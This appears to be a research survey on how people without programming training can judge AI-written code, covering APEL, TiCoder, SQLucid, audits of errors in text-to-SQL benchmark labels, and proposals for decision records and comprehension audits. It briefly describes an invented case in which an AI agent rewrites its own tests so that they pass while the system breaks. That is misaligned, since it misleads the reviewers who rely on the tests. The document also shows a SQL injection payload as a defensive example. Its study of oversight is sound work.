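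The method rates annotators by whether they agree with each other and with Codex. This works well when their mistakes are unrelated. But if most annotators misread a request in the same way, the one who reads it correctly appears careless, and the method gives less weight to that person's other answers too. Zhong and colleagues limited one source of shared error by choosing each annotator's follow-up questions from that annotator's earlier answers and pooling everyone's responses only at the end.

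### Programming by example and active learning

APEL belongs to a tradition called programming by example, in which a user shows a few inputs with their desired outputs and the computer searches for a program that fits them. Microsoft brought it to a mass audience in Excel 2013 with FlashFill, which completes a column of text after seeing one or more entries. The problem is that many different programs can fit the same few examples. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) puts the number as high as 10³⁰ and recounts an Excel author's warning that FlashFill can make mistakes that users do not notice.

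Mayer and colleagues built a tool that runs the candidate programs on the user's own data and, where their outputs differ, prompts the user to pick the right one. In their study, people who used it made significantly fewer errors and took no longer. They also slightly preferred it to browsing English descriptions of the programs, which surprised the researchers because earlier users had asked to see the programs. The tool built on a 2010 technique by Jha and colleagues that finds an input on which two candidate programs give different results.

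*Query From Examples* (Li, Chan and Maier, 2015) applied the idea to SQL. The user supplies a sample database and the table that the query should return. The system then shows altered databases with possible results, and the user only has to judge whether each result is right. The system keeps the altered databases as close as possible to the original, so the user has little new to read. APEL saves the user effort by keeping the database small, which also works for someone who has never seen the original.

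Active learning means choosing which examples a person should label instead of picking them at random. Pasupat and Liang used it to pick their five fictitious tables. When every answer was correct, tables chosen for information gain left a single group of programs in 32.7% of examples, compared with 22.6% for random tables. But they worked with one table at a time, treated all groups as equally likely, assumed accurate answers when choosing tables, and did not try to keep the tables simple. APEL mainly adds the language model's prior, the small databases of linked tables, and the allowance for human error.

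At about the same time, Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) described a similar system for Python, called TiCoder, in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*. Codex writes 100 candidate programs and 50 tests. The user sees a test, such as a claim that a function should return "true" for the text "aa_bb_cc", and replies yes, no or undefined. "Undefined" is for tests that make no sense, like asking for the square root of a negative number. TiCoder gives priority to tests that divide the candidates most evenly, and it eliminates every program that conflicts with a yes or no answer.

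A yes-or-no question is easier to answer but gives less information. In the department A example, asking "Is it 19?" yields at most one bit. If people still knew the answer 70% of the time, the expected gain would be 0.39 bits, compared with 0.67 for choosing among the outputs. People might well answer the simpler question more reliably, which would narrow the gap.

Lahiri and colleagues simulated the user of their system, TiCoder, with each problem's reference solution, so the replies were always right. On a set of Python exercises called MBPP, one reply raised the chance of getting a correct program from 48% to 71%. This overstates the user's contribution, because the 48% is for a program drawn at random from Codex's varied samples. Codex's single most confident attempt was right 62% of the time, and CodeT, which ranks programs by running them on model-written tests without user input,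 reached 64%. On HumanEval, another set of exercises, CodeT reached 59%, compared with 55% for TiCoder with one reply.

The benefit is clearer with more questions. After five replies, TiCoder reached 86% on MBPP and 84% on HumanEval, compared with 72% and 58% when Lahiri and colleagues picked the tests at random. But eliminating programs outright is safe only because this user never makes a mistake. Pasupat and Liang's results with crowd workers suggest that real users would sometimes reject the correct program.

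Later work still chooses questions by information gain but mostly leaves out human error. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, prove that if all solutions are equally likely and answers are truthful, the best question with a given number of possible answers splits the solutions into equal groups. When they tested this on code, it produced more accurate programs with fewer questions. They also tested it on a game in which a model guesses an animal, where treating the candidates as equally likely worked better than weighting them by the model's own probabilities.

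That result does not necessarily count against APEL's prior, because the two tasks differ. The game used 15 arbitrary animals, so a model's tendency to name dogs before armadillos was no evidence of which animal somebody had picked. For SQL, the query that Codex wrote most often was usually right, so ignoring its frequency would discard useful information. Kobalczyk and colleagues also note that their method's advantage shrank with more capable models, which were better at coming up with good questions unaided.

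Another way to choose between queries is to ask the user what the wording of the request means. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, do this for requests such as "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales". Their system might ask whether "after 2020" includes 2020 itself, or whether "sales" means a department or a job. It uses information gain to decide which question to ask first, then removes the queries that conflict with the answer. This works well for the request about Kyle's friends, where the user can say which Kyle they meant. It works less well for the example with the two Alices, because the user has no doubt about what "students who have both cat and dog pets" means. The mistake there is in the query, and the user can recognise it from the output without anyone having to describe it.

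## Non-programmers compared with database experts

Zhong and colleagues tested APEL with 11 university students who had never used SQL and neither had nor were pursuing a computer science degree. The students worked on 240 requests selected randomly from Spider and balanced across its databases.

The requests came in eight batches of 30, and each batch took one to two hours. Students could do as many batches as they liked and completed 20 in total, so an average of 2.5 people worked on each request. Each person answered an average of 1.84 questions per request, about databases that held eight records on average. A batch paid $15, plus $5 if more than 85% of the student's answers agreed with the researchers' corrected answers, or $10 if more than 95% did.

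Training consisted of a 12-minute video that explained how ID numbers link one table to another and warned of some common traps. For example, if a table lists Brazil as part of Europe, the student should treat that as correct. The video also warned that most mistakes come from careless reading, such as missing the word "no" in a request for battles in which no ships were lost in the English Channel. It also pointed out that two singers with the same name are two people. This was a useful hint, because the expert who wrote the faulty query about cats and dogs had missed the same point.

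### Results

The table gives the percentage of requests with the right query, by Spider's own difficulty levels.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's most likely query | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| Codex with one student's answers | 75 | 71 | 65 | 49 | 67 |
| Codex with all students' answers | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
| Spider's original experts | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
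| Candidate ceiling | 91 | 91 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

The students' answers closed a little over half of the gap between Codex and the candidate ceiling. The improvement over Codex is too large to plausibly be due to sampling error.

The students were correct on 83% of easy requests, compared with 93% for the experts. Even perfect answers would have brought the students to only 91%, because Codex proposed no correct query for the other easy requests. On hard requests, the students did better than the experts, with 73% correct compared with 63%. They did slightly worse on extra-hard requests, and Codex proposed no correct query for nearly a third of these. The differences between levels are based on few cases, since a level has 60 requests on average and ten percentage points is about six requests.

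On easy requests, using a single student's answers gave slightly worse results than Codex alone. With only one student, Zhong and colleagues eliminated outright any query that conflicted with the student's answers. Codex was already right on most easy requests, so there were more correct results that a student's mistake could overturn.

Only 72% of the students' individual answers were right, yet the students improved on Codex and ended with the right query 75% of the time. This was possible because APEL combined Codex's ranking with an average of between four and five answers per request. Wrong answers also tend to scatter over several options, so a single right answer can overturn Codex's ranking, as in the department A example.

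Human error explains only part of the gap between this 75% and the 91% that APEL reached in simulation, because the simulated annotator always agreed with Spider's original queries, even when they were wrong. Zhong and colleagues had prompted Codex with other examples from Spider, so its queries probably reflected some of the experts' habits. On the 240 requests, Codex alone scored 72% against the original labels and 59% against the corrected ones. Always choosing the best candidate query would have scored 94% and 88%, respectively. The simulated annotator gained 19 of the 22 points available, while the students gained 16 of 29, so the students' mistakes still lowered their score considerably.

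### What "equal to experts" means

The experts' 75% follows from the 61 corrections, which left 179 of the 240 original queries unchanged. The claim that the students matched the experts therefore depends on those corrections being fair.

To make the gold standard, two of the researchers answered APEL's questions about all 240 requests and discussed any disagreements. Where their answer differed from the output of Spider's query, they looked more closely and replaced the query if they thought their answer was strictly better. This method could favour the students, because APEL's small databases expose some kinds of mistake better than others. The researchers were more likely to notice an expert's mistake if APEL exposed it, and students using APEL were more likely to avoid those kinds of mistake.

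The researchers took several precautions. When a request was ambiguous, they kept the original query, which favoured the experts because a student who chose another reasonable interpretation could lose credit. They wrote down a reason for every correction, and Tao Yu, the corresponding author of Spider, endorsed the changes. According to Zhong's slides, they also inspected the SQL directly, compared it with earlier labels and talked to earlier annotators. The gold standard could include queries that APEL did not offer. For 12% of requests, none of the 16 candidates was correct, and all of those requests counted against the students.

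These precautions make it unlikely that many of the 61 corrections are wrong, but they help less with mistakes that nobody noticed. The sample of 240 requests also gives each 75% figure a standard error of nearly three points, so the students' true accuracy could be several points above or below the experts'.

The bigger problem is that the experts wrote their queries from scratch for the 2018 Spider dataset, while the students chose among queries that a model had written. The experts also followed different conventions. Text-to-SQL systems were weak at the time, so Spider's creators preferred short, plausible queries that would be easy to learn from. These conventions did little harm as long as researchers used Spider only to compare systems, because the training and test questions both followed them. Experts told to write queries that work on any data would probably have scored higher.

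Zhong and colleagues did not run the fairer comparison, in which experts would have the same candidates, tool and instructions as the students. The closest substitute is the two researchers' own use of APEL, but their answers became the gold standard. The study is good evidence that students and a language model can together produce labels as accurate as those the field had relied on, but much weaker evidence that students can judge queries as well as an expert with the same help.

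### The experts' mistakes

Many of the experts' queries worked on typical data and failed on a case that the writer had not considered.

Ties were one such case. For "Who is the youngest person?", the original query sorts people by age and returns the first. If two people tie for youngest, it leaves one out. Other queries went wrong on particular values. A query that counts countries whose form of government equals "Republic" misses a country listed as "Federal Republic". A query for the maximum of a column should also skip missing values.

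Joins also caused errors. An inner join combines two tables and keeps only the rows that have a match in both. One expert used it to list singers with their number of concerts, so singers who had never given a concert were missing instead of appearing with a zero. A left join would have kept them. The mistake is easy to overlook in the code, but someone who sees three singers in the table and two in the result will probably ask where the third went.

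Experts also misread what the data meant. Their query for the oldest recording company instead found the company that records the oldest orchestra. One participant pointed out the problem in a comment.

Some of these corrections depend on convention. *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* reports that the maintainers of BIRD, a newer collection of more than 12,000 questions and queries, decided in July 2023 to accept answers both with and without ties. Under that rule, the experts who wrote Spider would have scored somewhat higher. But a manager who asks who sold the most this month, and gets one name when two people tied, would reasonably call the answer wrong.

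### Complaints and untested claims

Some students found the work boring and said they would not want to do it again, which is a practical problem for a method that relies on careful reading. Others complained that arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456, was tiring even with a four-minute time limit. Vague requests also wasted their time. In "properties that are either houses or apartments with more than 1 room", for example, it is unclear whether the room limit applies to houses. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting people postpone hard questions and asking how confident they are in each answer.

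The students' pay totaled between $300 and $500, or $1.25 to $2.08 per request. This excludes the cost of computing and of building the system, and Zhong and colleagues did not compare it with the cost of hiring experts.

The experiment also used known answers in ways that a real project could not. Bonuses depended on the gold standard, and when a student's final answer disagreed with Spider's original query, the interface asked why they had not chosen Spider's answer. Students could no longer change that answer, but they could have learned something about Spider's conventions for later requests.

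Zhong and colleagues meant APEL to produce training data, but they did not retrain a model on the students' choices, so it is unknown whether labels that are 75% correct would have improved Codex. They also tested only university students and requests in English.

### Later audits of expert labels

Spider's error rate is not unusual. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) estimated that 27% of the labels in Spider's development set are wrong (95% confidence interval: 21% to 33%). Zhong and colleagues had corrected 25% of a sample from the same set.

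SALUS is an automated auditor. Four language models each write a query for every question, and SALUS combines any disagreement between those queries and the label with other clues, such as whether a question that begins "how many" has a query that counts something. It flagged 31.4% of Spider's labels. On 200 hand-checked labels, it caught 93% of the wrong ones and also flagged 9% of the correct ones. The corrected estimate of the share of labels that are wrong is therefore (31.4 − 9)/(93 − 9), or about 27%. Because SALUS works so differently from APEL, the similar result makes it less likely that APEL's way of asking questions produced most of the apparent errors.

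Newer collections also contain labeling errors. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined an official selection from BIRD and the public labels of Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider's much harder successor. An AI system wrote a report on each label, and SQL experts checked the reports and then looked for similar errors elsewhere. *MCI-SQL* also re-checked BIRD and corrected 412 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's development set. *NL2SQL-BUGs* had people check only the BIRD labels that GPT-4o flagged.

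| Audit | Labels | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) | Spider development set | 1.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 240 from the Spider development set | 25% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Spider development set | 27% |
| *NL2SQL-BUGs* | BIRD development set | 6.9% |
| *MCI-SQL* (2026) | BIRD development set | 27% |
| Zhou and colleagues | BIRD development set, November 2025 version | 37% |
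| Jin and Zhu | 498 from the BIRD development set | 52.8% |
| Jin and Zhu | 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow | 62.8% |

The rates vary so much partly because the audits differed in what they counted as errors and how they found them. Checking only what GPT-4o flags misses any errors it overlooks, so the lowest figures are best read as minimums. Jin and Zhu's figures are high partly because they count ambiguous questions and faulty background information as errors. For example, seven of the Spider 2.0 labels required systems to remove quotation marks from the output, although this requirement was not in the questions.

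Audits also involve judgement. Another paper on the same two collections, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* by Jin, Choi and colleagues, puts the error rate for Spider 2.0-Snow at 66.1%. Two PhD students who independently reviewed 298 BIRD labels for Zhou and colleagues agreed on 86% of them, and two professors settled the rest. The Spider 2.0 team updated its labels in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu's audit, so the 62.8% figure describes an older version. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, but the finding that at least a quarter of these labels have something wrong with them would be hard to dismiss.

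Extra expert review has still left many labels wrong. For BIRD, two people labeled each question independently before an expert review. Zhou and colleagues found 68 errors in a random sample of 200 labels from an earlier version, and 47 of those labels remained unchanged after five PhD students and engineers from industry finished another round of corrections in November 2025. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of checks and 5% in a second, but Jin and Zhu later found errors in most of the labels they examined.

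More than half of the faulty examples in Jin and Zhu's audit involved a misunderstanding of the data. One BIRD table lists both schools and school districts, and several queries about schools did not exclude the districts. A small database would not help a non-programmer notice this unless someone explained the column that distinguishes schools from districts. A well-chosen record can expose other mistakes. One BIRD query looked for the slowest lap in a race, but the database stored lap times as text, so "11:00" sorted before "2:00". The mistake did not show up with the original data, so Jin and Zhu added a lap of just over eleven minutes to make the faulty query return the wrong driver. APEL relies on the same technique.

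These audits make "as accurate as the experts" a less impressive standard than it sounds, and they also cast doubt on human benchmark scores. BIRD reports that data engineers and database students scored 93% on its hidden test set. If the labels there are as faulty as those in the development set, people who answered every question correctly would probably have scored well below 93%. So either the test set is much cleaner, or the people tested shared many of the label writers' habits.

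### What stronger models change

Models have become much better at this task. In 2024, the agent presented in *Spider 2.0* solved 21.3% of the tasks in that benchmark. Zhou and colleagues report that the leading scores are now above 90% on Spider 2.0 and above 80% on BIRD.

Those scores measure agreement with the labels, which is not always the same as being correct. If 37% of labels were wrong and every wrong label gave a wrong result, a perfect system would score 63%. Scores above 80% therefore suggest that systems reproduce some of the labellers' mistakes, that many wrong labels still give the right result on the databases provided, or that the test labels are more accurate. Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 BIRD examples and reran 16 systems on them. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh.

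Zhou and colleagues' hand-checked sample of 200 questions allows a cleaner estimate. By their figures, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the label in a single attempt on 117 of the 132 questions with correct labels, or 89%. These questions may be easier than average, since experts got them right. When the model's result differed from the expert's label, the label was usually wrong (51 of 66 cases), though the model was not necessarily right in all 51.

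Non-programmers therefore have less to add than they did in 2022, when Codex's first choice was wrong on 41% of requests and the students had plenty to fix. When the model proposing answers is right about 89% of the time, one person's answer is seldom enough reason to overrule it. Non-programmers would be more useful in cases where good models disagree.

A language model can also replace the person in a system like APEL. Zhou and colleagues describe SQLDriller, a 2025 system by Yang and colleagues that builds databases on which candidate queries give different results and asks a language model to work out the right answer on each. In Zhou and colleagues' test on 298 BIRD labels, SQLDriller caught 61% of the wrong labels, while SALUS caught 93%. Some of the gap comes from the models used, but SALUS still caught 86% with older models. Even on 71 mistakes involving cut-off results or duplicates,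 which specially built databases should be good at exposing, SQLDriller found 41 and SALUS with older models found 57.

SALUS depends on disagreement between models, so it has trouble when they all make the same mistake. It found only four of seven errors caused by inconsistent data, because every model ran its query on the same flawed database. It caught all 14 labels with ambiguous questions, which the models tended to interpret differently. A person still has to decide which interpretation the user meant, but does not need to know SQL to do so.

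## Judging larger software without reading the code

A database query is unusually easy to judge by its behaviour. It reads some tables, returns one table and changes nothing, so a small example fits on a screen. A booking website is harder to judge because it stores data, sends emails, takes input from strangers and has to keep working when hundreds of people use it at once.

Choosing among complete programs, as APEL does with queries, also gets harder as programs grow. Suppose a model gets each function (a small unit of a program) right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. A program with 100 functions would then be entirely right 0.6% of the time, and a set of 16 candidates would include a correct one only 9% of the time. Most of the alternatives below therefore deal with one function, query or spreadsheet column at a time, but somebody still has to divide up the work.

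### Approving tests

When Lahiri and colleagues introduced TiCoder, the Python system that asks users to approve or reject tests, they tested it only with simulated users. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a study with 15 people, all of whom could program in Python. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes them as professional developers, but nine came from academia.

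In each task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five. One assistant showed all five. The other two first asked the participant about two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers, which usually left three or four.

| | Right answers | Average time | Mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Approve or reject two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
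| Write the expected output for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 proposed as the output approved it, but half of those who had to write the output wrote 3. Recognising a right answer seems easier than producing one, though Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the model had proposed it.

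The 84% figure is weak evidence about non-programmers. They could answer the question about the missing number, but participants then had to choose among the remaining programs by reading or running them. The researchers also made sure that each test exposed at least one faulty program. Lahiri expects finding good tests for larger pieces of code to take a lot of computation, because TiCoder has to generate many plausible programs to see where their outputs differ.

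### Editing an explanation

Another approach is to translate the program into ordinary language and let the user correct the translation. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes STEPS, a system that turns an SQL query into numbered English steps, in the order the database carries them out. Fixed rules produce the English, so it is less likely to misdescribe the query than an explanation written by a language model. If the user corrects a step, STEPS rewrites only that part of the query.

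*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) added a view of the data after each step. In its example, a user asks which destination was the most popular in the first quarter of 2022 and which airport sent the most flights there. One step in the explanation keeps only the records for January. The user changes this to January through March, then adds a step for the year, which the query had left out.

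A user study compared SQLucid with two older tools, MISP and DIY, using the same underlying model for all three. MISP asks multiple-choice questions about parts of the query, and DIY offers drop-down menus for replacing things like column names. The participants were 30 university students, of whom 15 had never used SQL, ten knew the basics and five were fluent. Some of the 15 may have known other programming languages. Each student had ten minutes per tool to work through eight requests from Spider.

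| | Requests finished | Share of those right | Right answers, new to SQL | Right answers, fluent in SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 5.4 | 5.9 |

With SQLucid, newcomers did almost as well as fluent users. The earlier study of 24 students, ten of them new to SQL, found nearly the same accuracy for STEPS (86%), compared with 57% for MISP and 68% for DIY. The first query was right about half the time with every tool, so MISP's questions helped very little. These percentages leave out requests that students skipped or ran out of time for, which makes MISP look better, because students skipped 19% of requests with MISP and only 4% with SQLucid.

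The remaining percentages show how often people accepted faulty work. When students used SQLucid, about one in seven of the queries they considered finished was wrong, although their confidence averaged 6.4 out of 7.

A plain explanation can also make a wrong step sound right. One of the researchers worked through 100 requests with SQLucid and still got 11 wrong or gave up on them. In one case, a query searched for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database stored it as "France". The English description of that step sounds fine, but a result with no French people in it would have been a better clue. In the flight example, the explanation is the better guide, because someone who sees only the name of an airport can't tell that the query left out February and March.

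Users can also correct a plan before the AI builds anything. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested this with 24 spreadsheet users who knew how to use formulas but did not have to be programmers. For tasks such as making a household budget, an AI agent asked clarifying questions and then proposed a plan of up to seven steps. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, but only ten participants changed the first plan in any way, and only two edited its text directly. They preferred planning to working without it and made fewer corrections afterwards, but their finished spreadsheets had much the same features either way. Kumar and colleagues did not check whether the formulas were right. Participants gave far more information by answering questions than through the editable plan, which is some support for asking people specific questions instead of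 giving them a document to review.

### Looking at intermediate values

*Co-audit* (2023) describes ColDeco, a spreadsheet tool that lets people inspect a calculation without seeing its code. Suppose an AI-written formula turns a person's first, middle and last names into initials. ColDeco can split the formula into helper columns, one of which shows the first two initials joined, and it describes each column in plain language. If the result is wrong for people without a middle name, the user can see where the error occurs. ColDeco also summarises the rows to help users find the ones worth checking. Programming tools can show the value of each variable beside the code as it runs, but the reader then has to understand the surrounding code.

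In the second SQLucid study, eight people, four of them new to SQL, used versions of the tool with different features. Accuracy was 81.6% with the written explanation alone, 83.5% with intermediate results added, and 84.3% when SQLucid also highlighted the relevant data. The two added features made little difference to accuracy, but with both of them people finished 6.4 requests instead of 4.9 and felt significantly more confident.

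It also helps only if people look at it. In *TableTalk* (2025), spreadsheet users barely tested what two AI tools had built, and evaluators later found formula errors in both tools' results. People who can program often check lightly too. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted scientists' accounts of how they check AI-written code. In 53% of them, the scientist ran the code to see whether it worked without errors, or just said they had tested it. Only 23% mentioned inspecting the output, 19% reading the code, and 3% using a set of tests.

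### What people without programming training notice

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten people in marketing, sales and business development who had never worked in programming or data science. They gave them eight AI-written analyses of a television company's sales, each with at least one known flaw. Participants saw a plain-language account of the method and results, without the code. The researchers warned them that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to list any they found, and offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment.

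Even so, the group caught none of the flaws consistently, and everyone missed some serious ones. One analysis was supposed to find the effect of the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Another looked for the best level of spending on advertising and other sales drivers but considered only levels the company had already tried. No one objected, though spending more than before is an obvious idea for a marketer. Most also missed that an explanation of sudden sales peaks left out holidays.

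Missing technical knowledge was only part of the problem. Participants were better at spotting mistakes in the text than at noticing omissions. Some also raised false alarms. For example, one wanted to test the model on more data than was used to build it.

In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu broke the explanations into clear steps. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the problem with the single price. When each step also listed two alternative methods, four of nine noticed it, perhaps because there was more technical text to read. The alternatives did seem to help with some other analyses. The groups were too small to show which format is better.

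Several participants asked for graphs and concrete figures instead of descriptions of methods. One, a chief marketing officer, complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". This fits with APEL, where non-programmers did fairly well when they could compare an actual result with a small table.

The participants judged analyses and did not build any software. They were also looking for flaws in every answer, so the study does not measure how often people accept faulty work. In their own jobs, they would know the data better, but nobody would be paying them to look for flaws. The survey by Fawzy and colleagues, in which only non-developers reported never checking AI code, suggests that the lack of this incentive matters.

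### What examples cannot show

Suppose the owner of a small hotel asks an AI system for a web page where guests can look up their bookings. A guest types in the code from their confirmation email, and the program pastes it between two quotation marks to make a database query:

`SELECT * FROM Bookings WHERE Code = 'K7P2'`

The owner tries a real code and sees the right booking. A mistyped code finds nothing, and so does an empty box. Then a stranger types `' OR '1'='1` and the query becomes:

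`SELECT * FROM Bookings WHERE Code = '' OR '1'='1'`

One always equals one, so every booking matches, and the page displays the details of every guest. This attack is called SQL injection. The usual fix is to send the typed text to the database separately from the instructions, so the database never treats it as one of them. The safe and unsafe pages behave identically for every code the hotel has issued.

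The owner would immediately see the problem if somebody showed them that input and the resulting list of guests, but somebody has to think of the input first. TiCoder looks for inputs on which its candidate programs disagree, so it would miss this one if all the candidates paste the text in the same way and leak the same list. APEL changes the data in the tables, which would not expose this flaw either.

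Rare failures that involve no attacker are also easy to miss. A program that fails on 1% of inputs will pass 20 randomly chosen examples 82% of the time. A tester would need 299 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Some faults do not affect the displayed result. The hotel's program might show the right booking but delete an old one. A tool could list every record the program changed, but the owner would still need to know which changes to expect. Faults in timing are harder to catch. If two guests book the last room at the same moment, the program might accept both, and an owner testing alone will never see this. Lahiri counts side effects and simultaneous use among the open problems in checking whether software does what its users want.

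Small examples also hide inefficiency. A program that compares every booking with every other makes 190 comparisons for 20 bookings and about 5 billion for 100,000. At a million comparisons per second, the small case is instant and the large one takes 83 minutes. Small examples also don't show whether a program will be easy to change. If the tax rate appears in 12 places in the code, every price is right until the rate changes and someone updates only 11 of them.

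A formal proof can cover every possible input, but it only proves the properties somebody wrote down. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies it. An automated check found the gap by testing whether the specification would reject wrong outputs.

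### Approving decisions instead of changes

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, October 2026) proposes that people stop reading every code change. They would instead approve short written decisions, such as "do not store prices in the customer's browser", and contracts, which specify how parts of a system exchange data. Software and AI agents would check each code change against these records. A person would still have to approve any change to the records.

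Such records are useful because code can pass its tests and still break an agreement. In one of Gholinejad's invented examples, an AI agent changes a time value from seconds to milliseconds and updates its own tests, which pass. Another part of the system still expects seconds, so it would read a delay of 30 seconds as 30,000 seconds. A contract that states the unit would expose the conflict.

Gholinejad also gives a simple model of why reading changes stops working. The number of changes that rest on an out-of-date record and get past the reviewers is:

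r × [1 − (1 − s)^k] × (1 − ρd)

Here r is the number of changes, k is how many records each one relies on, and s is the share of records that are out of date. People read a share ρ of the changes and catch a problem in those with probability d. Gholinejad's illustrative values are k = 5, s = 5% and d = 0.8. Suppose reviewers can read 100 changes a day. If agents make 100 changes that day, about 4.5 problems go uncaught. If they make 1,000, people can read only a tenth of them, and about 208 problems go uncaught, 46 times as many. An automatic check that covers every change and catches 90% of these problems would miss about 23.

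The model's numbers follow from these assumptions and are not measurements. A change that relies on an out-of-date record may also be harmless. The automatic check is the weakest part of the argument because its accuracy depends on an AI agent as well as the records. The agent carries out the review in the first version of Gholinejad's system, OSTEON.

There is no evidence yet that OSTEON reduces errors. The projects that Gholinejad used to develop it contained no decision records. Gholinejad also examined 452 of the most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that 49% had files of instructions for AI agents. In the median file that named locations in the project, 22% of those locations did not exist, or 9.5% on a narrower count. This suggests that written records often fail to match the code, but some of the missing locations may be files that the software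 creates later. Files that had gone longer without an update did not have more missing locations, which does not fit well with the idea that records steadily decay.

A non-expert can judge a rule about prices much more easily than the code that follows it. The hotel owner could approve "guests may see only their own bookings" without any training. But that rule would prevent the leak only if the automatic check recognised that pasting typed text into a query breaks the rule. A more specific rule would be easier to enforce, but someone who had never heard of SQL injection would not know to write it.

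### Auditing whether people still understand the work

In the same month, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) proposed nearly the opposite in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They want AI companies to keep people who understand the work, and to show that they have done so. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or software and question the people responsible, at short notice and without letting them use AI to produce answers. For each important aspect, at least one person would have to explain the design, what the code does and why the team made its choices. Nobody would have to explain the inner workings of an AI model beyond what the field understands.

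If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything. Auditors would need to examine only a sample of projects. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

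The reasoning is that a person's approval means little if they do not understand what they are approving. As evidence that reviewers' attention is falling, Bodkin and colleagues offer an analysis of code changes from 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for other changes. However, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, that increase would have cut the rate by about 65%. So reviewers may be working as hard as before but have more to read. Each line would still get less attention, which is the main concern behind the proposal, but the drop does not show that people have stopped caring. The share of changes without signs of AI use that got a human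 review stayed at about 80%.

Comments are also only a rough sign of understanding, since a reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to add. No one has yet piloted the audits, so it is unknown whether auditors would agree on grades, whether teams could cram for the questions, or whether better understanding leads to fewer faults. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature and that auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it.

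An audit tests whether the people responsible for the work can explain it, which is easier than testing whether the work is sound. That could help a board member or regulator who cannot judge the work, but the auditors have to be experts. The hotel owner would fail as soon as an auditor asked what the program does with the text that guests type in, and would have to either learn or hire someone who knows.

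## How a system describes the difference between two text collections

In one study, a system compared customer reviews of Air Canada with those of its low-cost subsidiary, Air Canada Rouge, and reported that Rouge's reviews more often satisfied the predicate "mentions lack of legroom". A predicate is a short statement that is true or false of a single text. Checking the system's description takes no special skill, but collections in the study held about 17,000 texts on average, too many for a person to read in practice. A person can still answer the easier question of whether the predicate is true of a single review.

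The answers to this easier question are evidence about the system's claim because the claim is about how often the predicate is true. Suppose it is true of 40% of Rouge's reviews and 24% of Air Canada's. In a little over three hours, someone could read 100 random reviews from each airline and estimate the 16-percentage-point difference with a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is usually enough to show that there is a difference.

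Several descriptions can be true at once, since Rouge's passengers may complain more about both legroom and delays. A system can therefore score each description separately and report several, whereas APEL must choose among candidate queries because the user wants one correct query. A single answer also gives much less evidence here than in APEL. An answer about one well-chosen database can nearly settle which query is right, but learning that one review complains about legroom shows almost nothing until it is combined with answers about a couple of hundred other reviews.

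These systems usually propose dozens of predicates. Checking 60 of them on 200 texts each, with three people per text, would take 36,000 ratings. The systems therefore use a validator, a model that estimates how people would answer, and people check only a few of the results.

### From five texts a side to five descriptions

Zhong, Snell and colleagues built the first system in this line of work in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022). They used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, as the proposer and UnifiedQA, a smaller question-answering model, as the validator.

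GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so each prompt held five texts from each collection. Five random texts often fail to show a difference like the one in legroom complaints. With complaint rates of 40% for Rouge and 24% for Air Canada, the five texts from Rouge would contain no more complaints than the five from Air Canada about 41% of the time. To find texts that showed the difference more clearly, Zhong and colleagues trained another model to predict which collection a text came from. They drew texts from the 5% that this model was most confident about, from the top 20%, and from the whole collection. For each pool, they made ten prompts with different texts and had GPT-3 complete each one twice, which gave 60 candidate descriptions.

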